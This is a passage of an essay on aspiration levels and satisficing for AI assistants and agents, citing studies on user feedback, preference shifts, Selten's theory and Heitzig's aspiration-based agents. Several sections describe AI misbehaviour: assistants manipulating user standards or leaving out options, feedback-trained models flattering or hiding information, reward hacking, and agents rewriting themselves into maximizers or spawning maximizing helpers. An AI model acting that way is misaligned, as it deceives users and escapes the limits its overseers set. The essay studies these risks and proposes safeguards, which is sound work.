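where *q*<sub>a</sub> and *q*<sub>b</sub> are the qualities the voter perceives. Such a vote puts a lower limit on the threshold, just as passing over a flat does. But the limit may go out of date. Between May 2023 and August 2024, voters became more likely to reject both answers from the same pairs of unchanged models, while in 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. An old comparison may therefore still be useful when an old judgement of what is acceptable is not.

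Draws are harder to interpret. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) finds that they depend more on how difficult and subjective the question is than on how close the models' ratings are, so a draw may not mean that the voter found both answers good enough.

People also disagree about what is acceptable. For *PairPref* (2026), two annotators marked every acceptable reply in 400 situations, and they chose the same set in 62% of them. Both found no acceptable reply in 20 situations, and at least one found none in 46. An assistant that learned a single boundary between acceptable and unacceptable replies from many annotators would therefore often have the wrong one for a particular user.

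Developers may have had little reason to collect these judgements, because it is unclear how much absolute quality matters when training on comparisons. *AIR* (2025) found that pairs of answers scoring 9 and 7 were more useful for training than pairs scoring 3 and 1. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) found that absolute quality mattered much less than the difference in score. An assistant still needs to know what is acceptable to decide when to stop, even if absolute quality makes no difference to how well it ranks answers.

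### Accepting, editing and asking again

An assistant can infer what a user finds good enough from ordinary use, without a questionnaire. If a user edits a draft that scores 71 until it scores 84 and then sends it, their aspiration level seems to be above 71 and at most 84, as in the first flat search.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, train language models on this kind of evidence. They measure how much the user changes each draft, so an unedited draft scores zero. Unlike an ordinary reward score, this measure has a natural endpoint, because a user can't make fewer than zero changes. But they point out that a user may improve a draft only partly, so the edited version can still be far from ideal. Editing also takes effort, which again makes it hard to infer the user's standards. A user who leaves a clumsy sentence alone may not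 mind it, or may not think it worth fixing.

Other actions are just as open to interpretation.

| What the user does | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a draft unchanged | It was good enough | They didn't read it closely |
| Edits a draft and sends it | Only the edited version was good enough | They ran out of time to improve it further |
| Rephrases the request | The answer fell short | The first request was unclear |
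| Asks for more options | Nothing so far was good enough | They wanted something to compare |
| Moves on to another task | The answer was good enough | They gave up |

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes this feedback as a noisy learning signal and distinguishes between users who rephrase a request, point out an error, correct it or ask for missing information. A correction shows the assistant what was wrong, while a rephrased request may show only that something was wrong.

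*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) gives rules for judging from a programmer's next message whether the previous answer satisfied them. Thanks or a smooth move to the next step counts as satisfied, and a complaint counts as unsatisfied. A new error message pasted without comment, or a change of subject, usually counts as impossible to judge. An assistant that had to label these cases as satisfied or unsatisfied would learn a wrong idea of what the programmer finds good enough.

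An assistant can also set the standard too high if it infers it from positive reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trains models to earn heart reactions, partly because hearts are easy to interpret and correlate with longer-term satisfaction. But users rarely give hearts, and many answers without one were presumably good enough. An assistant that treated a heart as its threshold would keep working long after most users were satisfied.

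A short, well-timed question can clear up some of this uncertainty. Suppose an assistant shows flats scoring 81, 88 and 95, and the user takes the 95. The assistant could ask whether the user would have accepted either of the others if it had been the only one available. If they would have taken the 88 but not the 81, their threshold is above 81 and at most 88. To find out whether this threshold comes from the user's standards or from the effort of looking, the assistant should also ask whether, after it found the 88, they would have wanted it to keep searching if that took them no time or trouble.

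## How aspiration levels rise and fall, and how an assistant could shift them

An assistant can learn a user's aspiration level by asking or by watching them search, but it can't rely on that level forever. Someone who accepted a flat scoring 80 last year may want a 90 after a pay rise, or settle for a 65 after losing a job. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that people's goals can change significantly over months, and that most methods for training and evaluating language models don't account for this.

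*HorizonBench* (2026), a test of how well assistants keep up with such changes, includes a study in which 160 people completed seven surveys over 13 weeks. The test also uses simulated users who go through life events. Each event has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences, so the chance of at least one change after five events is 56%. One event can change several preferences at once, as when a new job affects both a person's commute and their budget.

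### Adjusting several goals

The economist Reinhard Selten described how people might adjust their standards when they have several goals and no fixed rate for trading one against another. He and Sauermann published the theory in 1962, and *Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (Selten, 1996) gave the first account of it in English. *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements* (Selten, 2011) explains it using a firm that cares about profit and market share.

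On this theory, a person sets a level for each goal and checks whether all the levels can be reached together. If they can, the person tries to raise the level of the most urgent goal by one step, and if that is impossible, tries the next most urgent. They stop when they can't raise any level. If the levels can't all be reached together, the person lowers the level of one goal, called the retreat variable, until they can, and then tries raising levels again.

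The four flats from the earlier example show how this works. A costs €980 with a 45-minute commute, B €1,090 with 38 minutes, C €1,180 with 29 minutes and D €1,300 with 20 minutes. Suppose the user adjusts their aspiration level for rent in steps of €100 and for the commute in steps of 10 minutes.

| Starting levels | Goal the user relaxes | Final levels | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 and 30 minutes | Rent | €1,200 and 30 minutes | C |
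| €1,000 and 30 minutes | Commute | €1,000 and 50 minutes | A |
| €1,100 and 40 minutes | Neither | €1,100 and 40 minutes | B |

In each case, the user can't tighten either limit by another step, so the process ends. They never compare A, B and C with one another. The flat they end up with depends on where they started and which goal they were willing to relax. Unlike someone who takes the first acceptable option, a person whose levels are attainable goes on to check whether they could have more.

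Selten tested the theory in two computer simulations. In one, participants ran a monopoly for 50 periods and chose their own goals, such as profit or brand awareness. In the other, they managed a financial institution that faced rare but severe crises. Participants chose more than one goal in over 90% of periods. Their behavior also tended to match the theory's three main predictions: people raise their aspiration level for exactly one goal when an improvement is possible, lower it for exactly one when their levels are unattainable, and otherwise carry out the plan.

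*Experimental Results on the Process of Goal Formation and Aspiration Adaptation* (Selten, 2008) reports that many participants in the monopoly task eventually almost stopped changing their aspiration levels. These participants tended to do better than the others. But some of them then departed from the theory to look for a more profitable plan, so people do sometimes ask whether a different combination would suit them better.

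Setting goals also seemed to help people handle risk. In the financial task, participants who chose their investments directly took more risk as quiet periods passed, while those who had to set goals kept their risk steadier. However, the software in these experiments always gave correct information about what was attainable. A user looking for a flat may have to rely on the assistant for that information.

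### Predicting people's decisions

Rosenfeld and Kraus (2011), in *Using Aspiration Adaptation Theory to Improve Learning*, tested whether the theory could help a computer predict what people will do. In their first task, 41 people bought televisions by visiting simulated shops. Prices averaged 1,000 with a standard deviation of 200, and each visit added 15 to the total cost. Shoppers could return to an earlier shop for free. The best strategy is to stop once the lowest price found is 789 or less, no matter how many shops one has visited. Participants practised until they had a clear policy and then made at least 20 more purchases each.

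Rosenfeld and Kraus used a program that learns decision rules from examples. For 30 of the 41 people, it found rules that combined a price with a number of shops, such as buying a television immediately if it was priced below 700 and otherwise buying the cheapest one after visiting five shops. Ten people's rules used only price, and one person's used only the number of shops. None of the 41 people followed the best strategy.

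The researchers interpret the combined rules as aspiration adaptation, in which a shopper hopes for a low price and gives up on it after several disappointments. But someone who got bored after five shops would follow the same rule. The researchers acknowledge that they stretched the theory, since Selten designed it for goals that people can't convert into one another and here everything was measured in money.

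Across nearly 5,000 decisions, always predicting that the shopper would keep looking was correct 78.56% of the time. Rosenfeld and Kraus also tried predicting from a single price threshold, the average price at which people had stopped. They estimated it from only ten purchases, using five different samples, and the predictions were correct at least 81.92% of the time, an improvement of about three percentage points.

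With 50 purchases, the estimated threshold was 767. Including the cost of visits, a shopper who always used that threshold would spend about 791 on average, compared with 789 under the best strategy. A threshold can therefore be wrong in theory but barely change what the shopper spends.

The other two tasks were negotiations, one over job terms and the other over a tobacco treaty between England and Zimbabwe. The program had to predict the next offer on each issue. When Rosenfeld and Kraus added information about which issues people typically changed at each stage, average accuracy rose from 69.8% to 74.5% in the job negotiation and from 56.0% to 62.8% in the treaty negotiation.

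These gains suggest that people tend to address issues in a predictable order, although the order may reflect bargaining habits as much as aspiration levels. The order also didn't reliably show which issues mattered most. In the treaty negotiation, the size of a tobacco fund carried half the total weight, but people changed other issues more often. An assistant could likewise be wrong to assume that the limit a user mentions most matters most.

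### When nothing meets the standard

Sometimes a person can learn how good an option is only by trying it repeatedly. Suppose an assistant orders a user's lunch every day and the user scores each meal from 0 to 100. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* analyzes a rule for such choices called risk-sensitive satisficing, which gives each restaurant the value

(*n*/*N*)(*m* − *S*).

Here *n* is the number of orders from that restaurant, *N* is the total number of orders, *m* is the restaurant's average score and *S* is the aspiration level. The assistant orders from the restaurant with the highest value. The table shows the values after ten orders.

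| Restaurant | Orders | Average score | Value if the level is 70 | Value if the level is 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 72 | 1.2 | −10.8 |
| B | 3 | 64 | −1.8 | −7.8 |
| C | 1 | 50 | −2.0 | −4.0 |

If the level is 70, A meets it and the assistant keeps ordering from A. If the level is 90, no restaurant meets it, so the assistant favors restaurants with a smaller share of past orders. It therefore chooses C, which it has tried least, even though C served the worst lunch.

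If the aspiration level is unattainable, the assistant never settles on one restaurant. As long as the restaurants' average scores stay the same, each one's share of orders approaches a value proportional to 1/(90 − *m*), where *m* is its average score. A then gets about 47% of the orders, B 32% and C 21%. The average lunch scores about 65, although ordering from A every day would have averaged 72.

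In the paper's simulations, the rule chose among eight options that each either succeeded or failed. When the researchers set the level at 100% success, the rule's losses, compared with always choosing the best option, grew steadily for as long as the simulation ran. They reduced the losses by lowering the level as evidence accumulated. For each option *j*, their method compares its average *m*<sub>j</sub> with the best average so far, *m*<sub>g</sub>, and calculates

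*S*<sub>j</sub> = *m*<sub>g</sub> + (*m*<sub>g</sub> − *m*<sub>j</sub>) × *τ*/(1 − *τ*), where *τ* = e<sup>−*nD*</sup>.

*D* measures how poorly the results for option *j* fit a success rate as high as *m*<sub>g</sub>, and *n* is the number of times the option has been tried. The new level is the highest *S*<sub>j</sub>, unless that exceeds the original level.

Suppose there are only two restaurants, one that has pleased the user 70% of the time and another that has done so 50% of the time. If the assistant has tried the second restaurant only four times, the aspiration level stays at an unattainable 100%, because that restaurant may still turn out to be better. The level falls to about 74% after 20 tries and about 70% after 50, as it becomes clear that the second restaurant isn't better.

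The researchers tested this only in simulations where the success rates never changed, and they haven't compared the rule with people's behaviour. Ito, Takahashi and Kono (2025), in *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits*, extended the rule to take the circumstances of each choice into account, with recommender systems in mind. They fixed the aspiration level in advance, so a developer using their method would still have to decide how to choose it. Lowering an assistant's threshold doesn't lower the user's aspiration level, so an assistant that couldn't find the 90 a user wanted should say so when it offers a 72.

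The rule is equivalent to estimating an option's quality as a weighted average of its past results and the aspiration level. The smaller the option's share of past trials, the more weight the aspiration level gets. In the lunch example, the estimate for C is 68 if the level is 70 and 86 if the level is 90. If people think this way, which the researchers offer only as a hypothesis, raising someone's aspiration level would make options they had given up on look attractive again.

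### How an assistant could move the standard

An assistant can satisfy a user by finding something better or by persuading them to expect less. Suppose it has time to look at five flats for a user whose aspiration level is 90, and has a 41% chance of finding one that is good enough. If it first convinces the user that 60 is more realistic, its chance rises to 92%, although the flats are no better. A developer who rewards the assistant whenever users say they are satisfied would therefore reward this persuasion too.

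A company that earns money when users browse has the opposite incentive. A user whose aspiration level rises from 80 to 95 has to look at 20 flats on average instead of five, and one whose standard is unattainable may never stop searching.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this kind of incentive mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them at first, so the system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one. But that exposure makes him enjoy them, so the system gains 100 points each time after that. Over three or more steps, the system gets the highest total by changing his tastes, even though Bob initially wanted never to see such material.

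Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual training of language models on human feedback creates a related incentive. People judge an answer after reading it, so a model can get better feedback by flattering them or hiding information. The paper's deliberately simple examples show that the incentive can arise, but not how often real assistants act on it.

An assistant could shift a user's standard without saying anything false. The user who starts at €1,000 and 30 minutes and relaxes the rent first ends up with C if they see all four flats. If the assistant leaves out C, they keep relaxing the rent until they reach D, which costs €120 a month more. If it instead suggests starting at €1,100 and 40 minutes, they get B.

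Honest information can lower standards too, as when a tenant learns that no flat in the city is as cheap as they had hoped. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story behind one of their examples can make the same influence seem desirable instead of objectionable, even though the mathematics stays the same. So we can't tell from the size of the change alone whether an assistant has manipulated someone. It also matters whether the information was true, whether the assistant left out anything important, and whether the user would object if they knew why it had chosen that information.

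Changing how far ahead a system plans doesn't reliably solve the problem. A system that considers only the next response has no incentive to persuade a user gradually, but it could still lower the user's standard in a single message. Planning further ahead can discourage tactics that eventually drive users away, such as clickbait, but a tenant who never learns about the better flats has no reason to stop using the assistant.

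### Users who ask for little

Some users have low standards before they ever use an assistant. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed people who stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Philosophers call the resulting preferences adaptive, and Elster distinguished them from preferences that a person deliberately cultivates. The economist Amartya Sen raised a related concern about poverty, that people who have long been deprived may learn to want little, so their satisfaction can be a poor measure of how well they are living.

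Suppose a tenant who has only lived in damp flats asks for anything dry, which we can score as an aspiration level of 40. An assistant that stops at the first acceptable flat looks at fewer than two on average. If that flat scores 45, the tenant takes it, and the assistant has more evidence that 45 is good enough. Under Selten's theory, the tenant would raise their standard if they discovered they could get a better flat, but the assistant stopped before checking whether they could.

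Respecting the tenant's stated standard could therefore entrench it. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar risk with a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences at the start and keeps acting on them. If the user initially endorses unhealthy thought patterns, the chatbot may encourage those patterns, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them.

However, an assistant can't assume that everyone who asks for little has adapted to deprivation, because a person can prefer moderation for its own sake, as Schmidtz argued. The assistant could tell the tenant that flats with good heating and a separate bedroom are available at the same rent, and ask whether they would like to see one. If the tenant understands this and still prefers the simpler flat, the standard is more likely to be their own.

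### Evidence that AI shifts preferences

Experiments on emotional support show that using an AI system can change what people want. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. Among the 944 people in the main analysis, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for future conversations, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

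The effect also appeared among people who had asked for a human. They rated the AI conversation lower than people who had chosen an AI did, but it still made them more likely to choose an AI next time. So if an assistant gives users something they didn't ask for and they later want more of it, that is weak evidence that the assistant was right to ignore their request.

Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The increase depended on the topics people were assigned.

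| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI, before | Would choose an AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Some people's preferences may have shifted because they learned that talking to an AI suited them, not because they were manipulated. After trying it, people also rated the AI as more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected. The researchers relied on what people said they would choose, not on whom they later turned to. They also didn't measure how good the support had to be, so the results are only indirect evidence about aspiration levels. A more direct test would be to ask renters what they would accept, randomly vary which flats an assistant shows them first, and ask them again a week later.

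### Safeguards

One safeguard is to judge the assistant by the level the user stated before the search. The assistant then gains nothing by persuading someone to drop from 90 to 60, because its chance of success in five looks is still 41%. But people can have good reasons to change their minds. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant judged only by his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there. A user who asked for a central flat might discover during viewings that they can't stand the noise, and an assistant judged by the original request would still have reason to recommend the centre.

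Since describing the market can sway the user's answer, the assistant could ask for the user's aspiration level before and after the description, and record both. Developers could then randomly assign users to see either the assistant's description or a neutral summary of the full market. If the average level fell from 80 to 76 with the summary and from 80 to 70 with the assistant's description, the assistant's description would account for the extra six-point drop.

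*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift people's preferences, compared with what would have happened under a baseline policy. The limit needs to apply to the total change as well as to each conversation, since ten shifts of three points would take a user from 80 to 50. But a strict limit could stop an assistant from telling the tenant in the damp flat about much better homes. A measure of total change doesn't distinguish honest information from pressure, so a developer would have to treat the two differently.

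Showing users what is attainable helps those who don't know they could have more, provided the assistant shows a fair sample, but it could also make contented users less happy. In Cho and Johar's experiment, people who had met a low target were less satisfied when told the full range of possible results than when reminded of their target. An assistant could therefore describe a modest improvement, such as a quieter flat at the same rent, without showing the best flat in the city.

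Periodic review can catch outdated standards, especially after events such as a new job or the birth of a child. But Carroll and colleagues warn that relearning someone's preferences may not undo earlier influence, because the person may now sincerely want what the system taught them to want. If the tenant had seen nothing better, asking them every six months whether a 45 is still acceptable would probably get the same answer. So a review should include some options the assistant would normally leave out.

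Carroll and colleagues also consider allowing a system to act only in ways that every version of the user, before and after any influence, would find at least as good as having no system at all. In several of their examples, the only policy that passes is to do nothing. The test may be easier to pass when choosing flats, because a user whose level falls from 80 to 60 still agrees that an 85 is better than a 65, and an 85 meets both standards. Finding a flat that meets the higher level means looking at twice as many on average, but that may matter little when the assistant does the looking.

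However, if the assistant always used the higher level, a company that profits from browsing could raise the user's standard and then claim to be respecting it. The user could guard against this by agreeing in advance how long the assistant may search before reporting back, and by having it report both levels.

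## Agents and language models built to meet a target

An assistant that searches for a flat can stop at the first listing that meets its threshold. An assistant that acts for the user has to choose among whole plans for, say, which landlords to contact, what to offer them and when to sign. The simplest way to apply a threshold to plans is to let the assistant follow any plan whose expected score reaches the threshold. This rule doesn't require the assistant to maximize, but it still allows it to choose the plan with the highest expected score.

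### Why a threshold on plans isn't enough

Suppose the threshold is 80. Writing to three landlords has an expected score of 82. Writing to every landlord in the city, booking two hundred viewings in the user's name and canceling all but one has an expected score of 97. Both plans meet the threshold, so an assistant following the rule has no reason to prefer the modest one.

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong argues that a satisficing agent, one built to meet a target, may turn itself into a maximizing agent. His example is an agent that must reach an expected total of nine paperclips, which it does once it is 90% sure of having made ten. If the agent can rewrite itself, it can meet this target by becoming an agent that maximizes paperclips. A maximizing agent always chooses the option with the highest expected total, so its expected total is at least as high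 as a satisficing agent's in the same position. When the satisficing agent's own plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, becoming a maximizing agent is the easier way to meet the target. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficing agents are as likely to be dangerous as maximizing ones, unless programmers manage to ban every way of doing this.

A reader called BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficing agent has to become a maximizing agent to meet its target. The agent, whose target is nine paperclips, enters a game show. If it loses a coin toss, it gets eight paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it nine and then, if it refuses, ten. A satisficing agent would take the nine, so before the toss it expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5 paperclips, which is below its target. A maximizing agent would hold out for ten and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. The satisficing agent therefore has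 to change before the game begins.

This example depends on the target being nine, the highest expected total the game allows. Any agent that meets that target has to play as a maximizing agent would. With a target of 8.5, the agent could have stayed as it was. Other readers pointed out that an agent that chose a whole strategy in advance would refuse the nine without rewriting itself. It would play like a maximizing agent in this game, but where several strategies passed the threshold, it could still choose among them in its usual way.

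The title of Armstrong's essay also overstates his argument. An agent whose present plan passes the threshold has no need to become a maximizer. But becoming one would pass the threshold too, so the design permits the change even when it doesn't favour it. The agent's choice then depends on something other than the threshold, such as the order in which it thinks of plans. As one reader remarked, a satisficing agent isn't well defined until someone specifies how it chooses between two ways of meeting its goal. Such an agent could also cause trouble without changing itself, by building a maximizing helper that carried on after the agent was satisfied.

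Requiring the agent to keep its expected score above the threshold in future doesn't solve the problem. In response to this suggestion, Armstrong argued that the agent would blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the threshold. It would then receive no new information, so its expected score could never fall.

### Adding an upper limit

Another possible fix is to cap the score, so that the agent gains nothing from exceeding the target. The cap has to apply to each outcome before averaging. Suppose an assistant is selling a user's old furniture and €90 is enough. One buyer will certainly pay €90, while another scheme has a one-in-a-thousand chance of bringing in €100,000 and otherwise brings in nothing. The scheme's expected return is €100, so it meets a €90 target for the average. If the assistant instead counts any amount above €90 as €90 before averaging, the scheme is worth only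 nine cents and the buyer is clearly better.

An agent with this kind of cap still maximizes its expected score. Once it has the €90, it can raise that score only by becoming more certain that the money is there, and it can always check again. Armstrong warns that his paperclip agent would obsessively count the paperclips it already had.

Capping the reward has nevertheless helped in training language models. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) tested different upper limits on the reward and found that they substantially reduced reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. A stronger penalty for departing from the model's earlier behaviour had a similar effect. The proxy score fell, but the model won more of its comparisons.

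Capping an agent's reward can remove the incentive to go to extremes, but the agent may still learn the wrong behaviour. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents had simulated needs and earned a reward for reducing them. Over a whole episode, this reward equalled the need at the start minus the need at the end, so it could never exceed the initial need. Instead of solving the task, the agents still learned to use an action that reset their needs. They did this even though, in every layout the researchers sampled, some way of solving the task would have earned more than satisfying the needs ever could.

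In *not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong considered a stricter design, in which an agent's expected total must lie between a lower and an upper limit. This agent generally won't turn itself into one that maximizes the same total, because its expected total might then exceed the upper limit. Suppose it must choose between two flats, each equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100, and its expected score must be between 51 and 53. Always taking the better flat would give 67 on average, and choosing at random would give 50. The agent could take the better flat when both score above 50 and choose at random otherwise, which gives about 52. Armstrong describes a rule of this form and notes that it doesn't correspond to maximizing any natural quantity.

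He doesn't consider the design directly useful, and it has some strange properties. The agent could still turn itself into one that maximizes something else, such as a quantity that is highest when the total falls within the limits. If it can't rewrite itself, it may prefer not to learn certain facts, because its response to them could move its average out of range.

### Passing a target forward

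Jobst Heitzig, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and his colleagues have worked to turn target ranges into a practical design. In *My lab's small AI safety agenda*, he argues that powerful agents shouldn't maximize anything, because nobody can define human welfare precisely enough for them to maximize it safely. He considers this necessary but not sufficient for safety, since a powerful agent with bad goals can do great harm without maximizing anything. He therefore also wants to prevent any agent, human or machine, from acquiring too much power.

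An aspiration-based agent receives a target for the expected total of some quantity, such as kilograms of apples or euros spent. The target can be a single value or a range, and the agent doesn't assume that more is better. Before acting, it works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could reach from each situation. It then adjusts the target at every step to keep it attainable. This avoids a problem with the rule in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, which never settles when its level is out of reach.

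Suppose a household asks for 10 kg of apples and the agent considers going to a market. There is an equal chance that the market has few apples, in which case the agent can bring home between 0 and 10 kg, or that it has many but sells only in bulk, in which case the agent can bring home between 10 and 30 kg. The lowest expected total is (0 + 10)/2 = 5 kg and the highest is (10 + 30)/2 = 20 kg. The target of 10 lies a third of the way from 5 to 20, so the agent aims for a third of the way up whichever range it finds:

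- If there are few apples, the new target is 0 + 10/3 ≈ 3.33 kg.
- If there are many, it is 10 + 20/3 ≈ 16.67 kg.

These two targets average 10 kg. In general, if the action's range runs from *l* to *u* and the next situation's range runs from *l*′ to *u*′, a target *e* becomes

*e*′ = *l*′ + (*u*′ − *l*′)(*e* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*).

The agent meets its target of 10 kg on average, but never exactly. It could have brought home exactly 10 kg in both cases by keeping the target at 10. But it would then have had to buy every apple when there were few, and the smallest amount on sale when there were many. Keeping the same relative position avoids these extremes but makes the result less predictable.

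A household that shops every week may accept this, because it can use one week's surplus to cover another's shortfall. An average is much less useful for a one-time decision. If a user has €1,000 a month for rent, an agent that is equally likely to sign a lease at €500 or €1,500 meets the target in expectation, but half the time it leaves the user with a flat they can't afford.

When no suitable action has the target within its range, the agent can mix two actions. Suppose the target is 10 kg, a corner shop can supply 2 to 6 kg, and a wholesaler can supply 14 to 40 kg. The agent can average 10 kg by tossing a fair coin to choose between buying 6 kg at the shop and 14 kg at the wholesaler. But it would then have to buy either the most the shop can supply or the least the wholesaler will sell. The market is a better choice because it lets the agent avoid both extremes.

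The target alone doesn't rule out reckless behaviour. At the market, the agent could also buy as much as possible with probability 1/3 and as little as possible with probability 2/3. Its expected total would again be 20/3 + 2 × 5/3 = 10 kg. If the design is safer than a maximizing agent, it is because of how it chooses among the many plans that meet the target.

Readers of Heitzig's agenda questioned whether an agent that doesn't maximize is possible, since one can describe any consistent behaviour as maximizing something. Heitzig agrees that such a description always exists. For any program, one can define a function that equals 1 for whatever the program does and 0 for everything else, and the program maximizes that function. But he is concerned with how an agent chooses its actions. An agent that looks for a plan within a range doesn't search for the highest value of anything, even if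 someone can later invent a function that its choice maximizes.

Another reader objected that the real danger is a capable agent whose goals differ from ours, whether or not it maximizes. If an agent turned 10% of the world into paperclips and the rest into other things nobody wanted, people would be no better off than with one that made as many paperclips as it could. Heitzig replied that people might survive an agent that used 10% of the world, but not one that used all of it. His reply works only if the agent leaves the other 90% alone, and a target for paperclips doesn't require that, so the agent also needs limits on its side effects.

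### Several measures at once

People usually care about more than one total. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, by Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and Oliver, extends the method to several measures. The user specifies a set of acceptable combinations, such as 14 to 16 kg of apples for €24 to €26. The set must be convex, which means any mixture of two acceptable combinations is also acceptable.

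With one measure, the agent uses two reference plans, one with the lowest expected total and one with the highest. With two measures, it uses three reference plans, whose expected results form the corners of a triangle. Any target inside the triangle is a weighted average of the corners. When the agent moves to a new situation, it applies the same weights to what the three plans would achieve from there.

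In the table, high and low prices are equally likely, and the target of 15 kg for €25 is the equally weighted average of the three plans.

| Plan | If prices are high | If prices are low | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy nothing | 0 kg, €0 | 0 kg, €0 | 0 kg, €0 |
| Buy many cheap apples | 24 kg, €36 | 36 kg, €24 | 30 kg, €30 |
| Buy fewer, better apples | 12 kg, €48 | 18 kg, €42 | 15 kg, €45 |
| Target, with equal weights | 12 kg, €28 | 18 kg, €22 | 15 kg, €25 |

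If prices turn out to be high, the agent aims for 12 kg at €28, and if they are low, for 18 kg at €22. It never has to decide how many euros a kilogram is worth, because the user's set of acceptable combinations already includes the trade-offs they accept. When the target is a set instead of a single point, the agent moves the set and shrinks it where necessary, so that everything in it remains attainable.

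Dima and colleagues prove that if the agent's expected totals can fall within the acceptable set, suitable reference plans exist, and an agent that has found them will keep its expected totals within that set. The proof assumes that there are finitely many situations and actions, that the agent can never return to an earlier situation, and that it knows how likely each action is to lead to each result. The agent can satisfy the second assumption by treating the time as part of the situation.

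The assumption about knowledge is much harder to meet outside a simulation. If the market in the earlier example has many apples only a quarter of the time, but the agent believes it does half the time, its targets of 3.33 and 16.67 kg will average 6.67 kg instead of 10 kg. The proof guarantees the target only within the agent's model of the world, so the agent can miss it in practice if the model is wrong.

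The calculations are manageable if the agent can list the possible situations. Preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible steps from one situation to another, and adding measures increases the work only moderately. The researchers couldn't prove how long it takes to find suitable reference plans, but in their simulations the number of attempts seemed to grow in proportion to the number of measures. If the results of candidate plans lay in random directions around the target, finding suitable reference plans for two measures would take five attempts on average. But an assistant that negotiates with landlords faces far too many possible conversations to list, so it would have to plan with a simplified model.

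A measure can also record whether an event happens, in which case its expected total is the probability of that event. For the flat search, the user could ask for at least a 90% chance of a flat scoring 80 or more and at most a 1% chance of losing the deposit. Such limits deal with the problem of the two leases, because a 50% chance of an unaffordable flat would exceed a limit of, say, 5%.

An agent asked to be certain of meeting its target would be maximizing again. In his videos on AI safety, Robert Miles raised the concern that a satisficing agent would try to make its chance of success as high as possible. One reader of Heitzig's agenda similarly suggested that an agent asked for a billion paperclips might eliminate humanity to improve its odds. Heitzig answers that, in his group's designs, the user states a desired chance of success sufficiently below 100%, so the agent doesn't need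 to be certain.

A request for *at least* a 90% chance still permits 100%, just as the naive threshold permits the maximizing plan. However, the acceptable range can shrink as the agent passes it forward. Dima and colleagues show that, when there is a single measure, an agent that starts with only a lower limit may therefore acquire an upper limit too, and then avoid maximizing in more situations than an ordinary satisficing agent would. A user who wanted to be sure of an upper limit could state one at the start.

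### Using the freedom that remains

Many plans can meet the same target, and Dima and colleagues use this freedom to make the agent more cautious. At each step, the agent can use any criteria to pick one candidate from the available actions. It also picks other candidates that can offset the first one's effect on the expected totals. It then calculates the probability of taking each one so that the average stays acceptable and the first candidate is as likely as possible.

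One criterion is "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to cause disorder. If each action has only one possible outcome, this is the natural logarithm of the number of different futures the agent could bring about, so it is about 2.1 for 8 futures and 6.9 for 1,000. An agent with the user's bank password could bring about far more futures than one with a €50 voucher, so this criterion favours the voucher if either would be enough for the task.

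The agent can also prefer actions close to a default behaviour, such as one learned from watching people do similar tasks. In the flat search, this would make the agent less likely to book two hundred viewings. Another criterion is to prefer plans whose results vary less, which would help the user who can't afford the €1,500 lease.

The researchers advise against simply taking the action that scores best on these criteria, because that would be another form of maximizing. They suggest adding the criteria together as a penalty and choosing each action with a probability proportional to

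e<sup>−*β* × penalty</sup>,

where *β* sets how strongly the agent avoids penalties. If *β* is 1 and two actions have penalties of 1 and 3, the agent takes the first about 88% of the time. They also consider some randomness useful in itself, as in quantilizers, because a randomly chosen action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

These criteria are heuristics, and the proof doesn't cover them. The proof guarantees that the agent gets an acceptable amount of fruit at an acceptable price, but not that it avoids causing harm in the process. The agent could even meet its target by hiring a maximizing agent for part of the work, as long as the expected totals stayed within the set. The disordering criterion might discourage this, but only if the agent's model included what the hired agent could do.

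### Learning to meet a target

The planning method requires a model that someone has already built. In an earlier project from 2023, agents instead tried to learn how to meet a target by trial and error. In the simplest version, an agent always aimed for the same relative position *λ* between the lowest and highest totals it believed it could reach. This reliably prevented it from maximizing when *λ* was below 1, but it didn't make the result predictable. In one small example, the highest possible total was 20 and the agent's expected total was 20*λ*², so an agent aiming for the halfway point (*λ* = 0.5) got 5 on average instead of 10.

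A second version adjusted the target at every step, as in the apple example. It showed promise in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards, but fell short in more complex settings, such as a simple boat race.

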